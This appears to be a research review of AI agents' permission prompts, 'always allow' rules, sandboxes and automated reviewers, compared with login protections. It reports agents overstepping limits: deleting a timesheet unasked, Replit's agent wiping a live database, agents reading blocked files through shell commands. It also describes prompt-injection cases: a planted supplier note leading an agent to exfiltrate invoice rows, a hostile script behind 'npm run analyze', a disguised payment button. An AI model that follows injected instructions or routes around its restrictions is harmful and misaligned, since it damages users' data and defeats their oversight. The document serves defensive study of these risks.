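The "allow" rules covered 15 overreach actions, and all 15 ran. The "ask" rules covered 199, and 133 of them (67%) ran. Fewer ran under "allow" rules because participants wrote only ten of them, not because those rules are safer than prompts. If participants had chosen "allow" every time they chose "ask", another 66 overreach actions would have run, for a total of 214 out of 245.

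Going by Yan's counts, five of the ten "allow" rules were for deleting things. The people who wrote them may have been thinking of junk mail, and the assistant did use the permission to throw away a promotional email and a duplicate itinerary. In all five cases, it also permanently deleted an old work timesheet without asking.

These rules differ slightly from "always allow" in an agent product, because participants wrote them before seeing any request, while a user who clicks "always allow" has seen at least one. But a lasting approval for a file tool is about as broad as Yan's "delete something", and it would also have let the agent delete the timesheet.

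### What the prompt shows

A person can read a prompt carefully and still miss the harm, because the harm may depend on something the agent did earlier. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give an example:

1. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor the summary totals only.
2. A planted instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`.
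3. The agent asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

The auditor is an approved recipient, the tool is permitted and the file name is ordinary. The user would have to know what went into the file to see the problem.

Hossain and colleagues designed a prompt for such cases called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's original instruction, shows the exact action, and describes the combined effect in one sentence (in this case, that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows). It does not say whether this breaks the user's instruction. To compare it with three other prompts, they had 80 volunteers, 20 per prompt, make 12 decisions each, for a total of 960.

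| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The tool's exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

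The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so comparing them tests only how the prompt arranged those facts. The unsafe approval rate was 32.5% with the log and 24.2% with the ledger, but the result is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points in the ledger's favour to 3.8 points against it. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, each version led to seven unsafe approvals out of 30.

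The larger drop in the miss rate, from 55.0% to 32.5%, came from giving people more information. The miss rate therefore depends partly on the prompt, and an always-allow rule removes more protection in a product with good prompts. The rule would give up the chance to stop 45 of every 100 unsafe requests when prompts use the short description, and 76 of every 100 when they use the ledger.

Good prompts also take longer to read. For someone who answers 30 a day, the short descriptions would take about 8 minutes and the ledger 17, which is another reason to click "always allow". Real users would probably read less closely than the study's participants, because half of the requests in the study were malicious and real users rarely see a malicious one.

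### A game with 409,000 decisions

Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 rounds of a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed about one threat in three.

Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands but 35.0% of the commands that went beyond the agent's task, such as one that read a file of stored login details. Nothing visibly breaks when an agent reads a file, which may be why people let it pass.

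The command that fooled the most players was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. Like `npm test`, it runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. In the game, the script sent data to an outside server, and a log just above the prompt showed the script's contents. Players missed the three threats hidden behind script names 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other attacks that stole data or ran hostile code. A user who saves a rule for such a command therefore gives up a check that did not work very well.

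Players also refused many harmless commands. For example, they blocked a command that clears old build files, a routine step in many projects, 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Seven percent of players approved everything.

Wauters warns against applying the game's numbers to real work, where threats are rare. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew it was a test. Within a round, miss rates fell at first and then rose towards the end, possibly because players got tired or rushed as time ran out.

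### One dangerous command in a session

Anthropic ran a test that was closer to ordinary work in that each person faced only one dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, a miss rate of 86.4%.

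| Experiment | Share of the judged requests that were harmful | Share of the harmful requests that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Wauters's game | About 34% | About 34% |
| Yan's per-action group | 39% | 40% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 55% |
| Anthropic's testers | One prompt per session | 86% |

People probably look more carefully when they expect trouble, which would explain much of the gap between the testers and everyone else. Anthropic's testers arguably also had an easier job, because Anthropic chose plainly dangerous commands, while the overreach in Yan's experiment was fairly mild.

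The testers worked in a study environment with none of their own files at risk. Developers working on their own projects may take more care, and they know better what belongs in them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the figures while making auto mode the default and reported that auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that people tire of confirming things, but wants more independent verification of the company's claims about prompt injection.

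If the testers are representative, permission prompts stop about 14 of every 100 dangerous commands. An always-allow rule would let through only those 14 more on average, though the increase would be larger for a careful user.

### How much of it is fatigue

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the clearest measurement so far of approval fatigue, but fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because the testers who reached 50 prompts could have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

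Even if fatigue caused the whole drop, it explains only a small part of the misses, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. They caught a smaller share than the most tired reviewer in Turan's simulation, who caught a fifth. Always allowing routine commands in order to stay alert for the rest therefore has a limited benefit. If it kept the testers as alert as they were at the start, they would catch perhaps 12 more dangerous commands in every 100.

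*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked for a similar decline in real work, though in code review, where people decide whether to accept code an agent has already written, rather than in permission prompts. As reviewers gained experience with agents' code, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. However, they also spent longer on their reviews, which does not fit with approving code without paying attention. The agents' code may also have improved, in which case a rising approval rate would be reasonable.

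### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

Anthropic reported in the post explaining auto mode that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. These approval rates don't show how often users approve requests they should have rejected, so they don't prove that nobody reads the prompts, although people often cite them as proof.

Users with the same approval rate can differ in how well they catch harmful prompts. For example, three users might each get 1,000 prompts, one of them harmful. The first refuses the harmful prompt and 29 harmless ones. The second refuses 30 harmless prompts and approves the harmful one. Both have an approval rate of 97%. The third shows perfect judgement by refusing only the harmful prompt, and has an approval rate of 99.9%.

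An approval rate sets a lower limit on the miss rate if harmful requests are common enough. Let *r* be the share of prompts that users refuse and *p* the share that are harmful. Users cannot catch more harmful requests than the total number they refuse, so the miss rate is at least 1 − *r*/*p*. If 10% of prompts were harmful and users refused 3%, they would have missed at least 70% of the harmful ones. At that refusal rate, the formula sets no limit if less than 3% of prompts are harmful, which seems likely for Claude Code.

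Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests they pay more attention to plans, but people can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while a request to run the project's tests gives them little to disagree with.

Researchers can measure a miss rate only if they know which requests were harmful, so planted commands are more informative than a product's usage statistics, even though those statistics come from real work.

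### What developers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that after many similar requests "I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a fast tool.

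In the same survey, 22.4% of respondents refused blanket permission and wanted to be asked each time. Being asked helps only if people read the prompts, and Yan's participants, who mostly chose to be asked, still approved most of the overreach.

Attention also depends on the request. More than three-quarters of the respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 98.1% were more willing to allow reading than other kinds of access. This habit is reasonable for preventing damage to files, but it is a poor defence against leaks, which often start with reading a file of login details. Wauters's players missed commands to read such files more than any other kind.

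Salerno and colleagues argue that products should not treat repeated approvals as a sign of what the user wants, because people may click "allow" out of fatigue or under a deadline. The argument also applies to always-allow rules, because the file that stores a rule doesn't record whether the user thought about it or only wanted the prompts to stop.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its permission prompts without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports how often 203 users of coding agents said they approved seven types of action without close review. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one type. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%, and the difference between them and the other users was small enough to be due to chance. For individual types of action,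 the figures ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Among people who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also see more prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents alone seems unlikely to make people read prompts.

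Both surveys rely on self-reports from volunteers rather than a representative sample. People who skim prompts may not admit it or may not notice they do it, so the true figures for inattention could well be higher. But approving a familiar command without close review is often sensible.

People can also supervise an agent by watching it work and stepping in. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on usage data from Anthropic, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. Someone who clicks through the prompts may therefore still be watching the work. Watching can catch an agent heading in the wrong direction, but usually not in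 time to stop it from sending an email.

### Approving a login

A second factor doesn't depend on this kind of judgement, because the website checks the one-time code, and that check works just as well when the user is tired. Users can still make mistakes, such as typing the code into a fake login page.

Push notifications are closer to permission prompts. After someone enters the password, an app on the user's phone asks whether to approve the login. Attackers who have the password can trigger these notifications repeatedly. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, calls this multi-factor authentication (MFA) fatigue. It describes attackers sending hundreds of prompts in a short time until the user approves one by accident, out of annoyance, or in the belief that it is genuine.

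*Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports that about 1% of Microsoft's users accept a simple approval request on the first try, so a single notification is still a fairly good check. If every further request had the same independent chance of being accepted, an attacker who sent 100 would get at least one accepted 63% of the time. The real figure may be quite different, since some people would never accept and others would wear down.

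A login prompt on a phone is also much easier to judge than an agent's permission prompt. Users know whether they have just tried to log in, so an unexpected notification is suspicious in itself. An agent's prompt nearly always appears while the user's own task is running, and harmful requests arrive in the same way as harmless ones.

The login check is therefore more valuable to keep than the permission prompt. A single push notification would stop about 99 of every 100 impostors who had the password. A copied remember-device cookie can remove nearly all of that protection, but only against impostors who have a copy, and most do not. A permission prompt stopped about 14 of every 100 dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, so an always-allow rule had much less protection to remove.

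A 2FA check and an agent's permission prompt take about the same effort, but prompts from a coding agent come far more often. *DuoLungo* (2026), a study of the login product Duo with 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine, found that a push notification adds nearly 8 seconds to a login. People in Yan's per-action group also took about 8 seconds per prompt.

CISA recommends number matching as a stopgap for organisations that cannot yet use a login method that resists phishing. The login screen shows a number that the user must type into the phone app. A user who did not start the login cannot see the number, so an attacker gains little by sending more notifications. Microsoft also adds the login's location and the app's name to the notification. According to Weinert, the two measures together eliminated these attacks in the customer environments Microsoft studied.

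Number matching would do little for agents. It proves that the person approving the login can see the screen where the login started, and an agent's user can already see the agent's screen. Typing a number might slow down someone who clicks too fast, but they still would not know what is in the attachment. Adding context is more promising, although Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had far more context than a login notification gives and still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

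## Tests of designs that limit a standing permission

People approve many harmful requests even when the prompt is informative, so some designers try to make the saved permission less dangerous. Websites do this with remembered devices by letting the cookie expire, canceling it after a password change, or still asking for a code when a login looks unusual. Agent designers have built versions of most of these protections, and researchers have tested several, though often with simulated users.

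### Permissions that run out

Some agent permissions already end with the session, such as Claude Code's approval for file changes. A time limit does less against an agent's mistakes than against a stolen cookie, because an agent can do so much before the time is up. Zhong and colleagues note that one session can run to hundreds of steps. If an agent makes 300 calls in an hour under one always-allow rule, it uses that rule as many times as somebody who logs in once a day would use a remember-device cookie in about ten months. If one in 1,000 calls covered by the rule is harmful, the chance of at least one harmful call in that hour is about 26%. A limit on the number of calls would match the risk more closely than a time limit, although the first call could still be harmful.

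Expiry works better against approvals that pile up. Each "always allow" widens what the agent may do, which Wang, Li and Tian call "scope creep", and they found no product with a principled way to narrow those permissions again. In Gemini CLI, Zhang and colleagues measured that 12% of new actions skipped the prompt after one task and 84% after 64. Clearing the approvals after each task would presumably keep the share near 12%. Codex would gain little because its approvals are narrower, and Goose's approvals are so broad that its prompts would soon stop again after each reset.

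Ending a permission when the task ends makes more sense than ending it at a set time, because the user approved the action for that task. But the product then has to detect when a task is over, which is hard in a long conversation where the user keeps adding requests.

### Checking the action against the approval

Chrome ties a session to a computer so that a copied cookie fails elsewhere. An agent usually stays on the right computer, so binding has to cover the details of the action. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built this into a web browser that an agent operates. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay Alice $20:

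1. The agent fills in the payment form and prepares to submit it.
2. The browser reads the recipient, the amount and the destination from the form itself. It ignores the button's label and the agent's own summary, because a malicious page can influence both.
3. The browser shows these details on a card outside the web page, where the page cannot change them. The card carries a warning if the recipient or amount did not come from the user's instruction.
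4. The user approves, and the browser records the recipient and the amount.
5. As the payment request leaves, the browser compares it with the record. If the page has swapped in another payee, the browser stops the payment and shows a new card.

The team tested the card on 24 scenarios, 13 of them attacks. In one attack, a button labelled "Save draft" made a transfer. The main results come from 293 trials with five models, divided among the three setups below and a variant of the card:

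| Approval step | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Prompts per ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Prompt based on the button's label | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |

The ordinary prompt barely helped because the label hid what the button did. The card stopped every attack and caused no wrongful refusals.

However, a program played the user and refused every card that had a warning. The zero therefore shows that the browser spotted the attacks, but not that people would refuse them. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 24% of unsafe requests with the best prompt. The agents here attempted the harmful action in 76% of trials, so if real users approved 24% of those attempts, attacks would succeed in about 18% of trials. Irshad and colleagues also did not systematically test pages that change after approval,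 which they leave to future work.

The user still has to respond to the card almost once per task, so it is not a standing permission. But a saved rule could use the same comparison. A user might permanently allow payments of up to $20 to Alice, and the browser would check each outgoing payment against that recipient and limit.

Binding covers only the details the product compares. In the earlier invoice example, the agent sent `report.csv` to the right auditor, so a check on the recipient would have passed. The product would also have to detect that the file contained the full invoice rows.

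### Rules for folders and files

Zhong and colleagues responded to the 290 reports of damaged and leaked files by building YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the computer's files. Every command the agent runs goes through it. For each file or folder, the user can allow everything, allow reading only, allow reading but require a prompt for changes, require a prompt for any access, or block access. A subfolder follows the rule of the folder above it unless the user gives it its own rule.

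YoloFS can catch file access that rules matching a command's text miss. For example, an agent might build a project containing a malicious add-on, whose script tries to read the key that the user's computer uses to log in to other machines. An always-allow rule for the build command would let the script read the key. YoloFS lets the build start but pauses before the script reads the key and asks the user about that file. The user can answer "deny and do not ask again".

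Users can change a rule during a session, and the change applies the next time the agent tries to open the file. YoloFS keeps the rules for later sessions and rejects any attempt by the agent to edit them. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software around a model, also recommends keeping standing permissions out of the model's reach.

YoloFS also holds back the agent's changes until the user accepts them, and lets the agent undo the effects of a single command. The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, but the user could still restore the original files.

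On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code averaged 0.4 prompts per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and succeeded about equally often either way. Codex, using its sandbox, also averaged 0.4. A program answered all the prompts and chose "don't ask again" whenever it could, so this test measures how often prompts appear but not how well people answer them.

The 11 damaged projects had at most 41 lines of code each. After a long session on a real project, a user might face hundreds of changed files and accept them all without reading them. YoloFS also cannot take back a sent email or make the agent forget a password it has read.

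### Permissions that overlap

Online services need a similar design, because a calendar or a bank account is not a folder on the user's computer. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) defines a permission as a resource combined with an action, such as reading the calendar for July 2026. When the agent makes a call, the system lists the permissions the call needs and subtracts those the user has granted. The call runs only if none remain. If a call needs January and February but the user has granted only January, the system refuses the call and shows the user that February is missing. On web pages, the system hides the parts the agent has no permission to see.

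Users can remove a permission at any time, which they can't do with folder access in Claude Cowork, but removing it may not end the access. If a user lets the agent read the calendar for October 2026, later lets it read the whole year, and then deletes the October permission, the agent can still read October. Sharma and Grossman warn about this overlap and leave users to manage it. A dashboard could help by showing what the agent can still reach after each deletion.

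The evidence for AC4A is two case studies, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking. They show that the system can enforce such permissions, but not how much harm it would prevent or whether ordinary users could write good ones. AC4A also relies on each application to report correctly what a call accesses. If a calendar reports that a call needs only January, but the call reads until mid-February, the agent sees two extra weeks.

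### Predicting the user's next answer

Narrow permissions mean that someone has to write more of them, but software could learn from a user's past choices and answer for the user. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* describes a system that does this for personal data. Participants read short fictional situations and said which data they would share. The system then predicted each person's choices from that person's earlier answers and those of similar people.

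It was right in 85.1% of decisions overall and in 94.4% of those it was confident about. But an accuracy score weights all errors equally, even though wrongly releasing a medical record matters far more than wrongly withholding a postal address.

People answering questions in a study also have time to think, whereas in daily use the system would learn from tired clicks too.

A user's past answer may also depend on something the system cannot see. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks an agent to forward the details of a family reunion. Perhaps only the user knows whether the sender is a relative. If the user approves a cousin's request and the product turns that approval into a rule, the rule could wrongly allow the next request, which might come from a stranger posing as family.

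Brigham and colleagues compared six ways of involving the user across three situations and three kinds of simulated user. User input could significantly improve privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the user's effort. No design did best in every situation. Because the users were simulated, the study is stronger evidence that a design's performance depends on the user's habits than it is of how well any one design would work in practice.

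### A second model as reviewer

The agent counterpart of asking for a code after an unusual login is automated review. Its error rates vary enormously with the kind of action tested:

| Product and test | Harmful or out-of-scope actions approved | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic's figures from real use | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | 11% | – |
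| Claude Code, attacks written by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | – |
| Claude Code, AmPermBench, April 2026 | 70% | 32% |
| Claude Code, AmPermBench tasks, November 2026 | 54% | 37% |
| Codex, AmPermBench tasks, November 2026 | 93% | 10% |

AmPermBench is Ji and colleagues' set of vague tasks, in which an action is often wrong only because it breaks a limit the user never mentioned. The actions in the other tests were more plainly wrong. The April row covers only the actions that reached the reviewing model.

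Vague requests also make agents more likely to propose out-of-scope actions. Yang and colleagues found that when a request named its target directly, Claude Code and Codex never proposed an out-of-scope action, and Qwen Code did so for 3% of requests. When the request gave a range of ticket numbers instead, the three products did so for 34% to 63% of requests.

Even with clear limits, a reviewer needs information about what the action will affect. A command to cancel a job on a shared computer may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the results of an earlier search. The reviewers in Claude Code and Qwen Code do not read those results. In a separate test of nine models, reviewers given the user's limits approved 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations without access to earlier results and 4% with access.

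The file edits that Claude Code never sends to its reviewer had the largest effect in AmPermBench's cleanup tasks. When the expected command was unavailable, as it sometimes was, the agent edited the project's records directly. In these tasks, 92.9% of the unsafe actions went through.

Prompt injection tests gave better results. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. In Codex, 5.83% succeeded with automated review and 19.03% with full access, so review stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The Claude result is weaker evidence of what review does, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks off. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer soon after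 the test.

Adding a human reviewer to auto mode may not help much. Anthropic's paid testers refused only six dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. The two together would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

Automated review also does not cover every standing permission. In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside very broad saved rules but applies the user's other rules before the review, so a command that matches a narrower always-allow rule is never reviewed. A website, by contrast, can check a remembered device's location at every login.

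### Limits that no approval can lift

A "never" rule blocks an action even if another rule allows it. Zed checks these rules before any "always allow" rule. It also has a few built-in blocks that no setting can remove, such as a block on commands that delete the whole disk or the home folder. *Metis* (2026) describes an agent design with a read-only planning mode that overrides saved rules, so an old "allow" cannot authorise a change during planning.

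Putting refusals first sounds easy, but Joshi's own agent software failed the checklist item that requires it.

A "never" rule is also useless if the agent can reach the same result by another route. In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, a restriction on one tool did not apply to shell commands. For example, an agent that could not read a file with its file tool could read it with a shell command. Zed's built-in blocks apply only to the terminal and match the command's text, so they would not block a harmless-looking script that deletes the same folder.

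A sandbox is stronger because the operating system applies it to every command, however the agent words it. But the same reports include 41 in which a sandbox interfered with legitimate work, such as running tests, or left files inside it exposed. When a command fails in Codex's sandbox, Codex asks to run it outside. It did this in all 11 hidden-damage tasks, with a prompt that showed the command but not the damage.

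People also have to put the boundary in the right place. Wang, Li and Tian cite a July 2025 incident in which Replit's agent deleted a live database during development work. They attribute it to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to live systems.

Even a strict limit depends on accurate information. An unrelated paper also called *Janus* (2026) tested a fixed check on loans. A model approved six loans outside its mandate, and the check refused all six. A further test replaced the model with a stand-in programmed to approve everything. The check stopped all 41 loans declared as over the limit but allowed payment of seven whose declarations understated the request.

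### The case for "always allow" inside limits

The best argument for standing permissions is that a good limit removes most of the possible loss, which leaves little for prompts to prevent. The earlier example had an expected loss of $20 from overwritten files and $1,000 from wiped databases per 1,000 calls. Suppose a sandbox now keeps the agent away from the database. The table compares a careful user, who misses a third of harmful calls, with one who misses 86%, as Anthropic's testers did:

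| Setup | Expected loss, careful user | Expected loss, typical tester |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every call, no sandbox | $340 | $881 |
| Always allow, no sandbox | $1,020 | $1,020 |
| Prompt for every call, sandbox | $7 | $17 |
| Always allow, sandbox | $20 | $20 |

With the sandbox, answering 1,000 prompts takes 83 minutes at five seconds each and saves the careful user $13 and the typical tester $3. Even if the sandbox failed to stop one database accident in ten, a user who chose "always allow" would lose $120, still much less than the careful user loses with prompts and no sandbox. Being able to undo changes to files would also reduce the remaining $20 loss.

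The dollar amounts are invented, but the argument holds whenever the limit blocks the worst outcomes. It often does in coding, where an agent can edit and test a copy of a project without touching live systems. It does so much less often for email, because a sandbox that allows any email at all may allow one that leaks a customer's records, and nobody can undo that. A user who wants to save a permission for email should at least restrict it to particular recipients, and one for payments should also limit the amount.

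People also loosen limits that annoy them. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. The company recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even in auto mode.

The evidence for these protections is uneven:

| Protection | Form for remembered devices | Form for agents | Strength of the evidence for agents |
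|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The cookie stops working after some days | The permission ends with the session or task | Weak. It should slow the build-up of approvals, but a harmful call can come within minutes |
| Binding | A key ties the login to one computer | The approval covers only a certain recipient, amount or configuration | Moderate. The Verifiable Action Card stopped every attack tested, but with a simulated user |
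| Narrower scope | The cookie skips one check, for one user in one browser | Rules cover particular files, folders or calendar dates | Moderate for files, from YoloFS's tests on small tasks. Weak for online services, with only case studies |
| Withdrawal | The site cancels remembered devices when the password changes | The user deletes the permission | Weak. Prototypes support it, but overlapping permissions can keep the access alive |
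| Learning from past choices | The site recognises a familiar login pattern | A model predicts what the user would allow | Weak to moderate. One system predicted 85.1% of choices in fictional situations |
| Risk-based re-checking | The site asks for a code when a login looks unusual | A second model reviews the action | Mixed. Good against obvious danger, poor when the user has not stated the limits |
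| Limits that override approval | The site requires a new check before sensitive steps | Sandboxes and "never" rules | Moderate. They can block whole classes of damage, but reports show gaps and badly placed boundaries |
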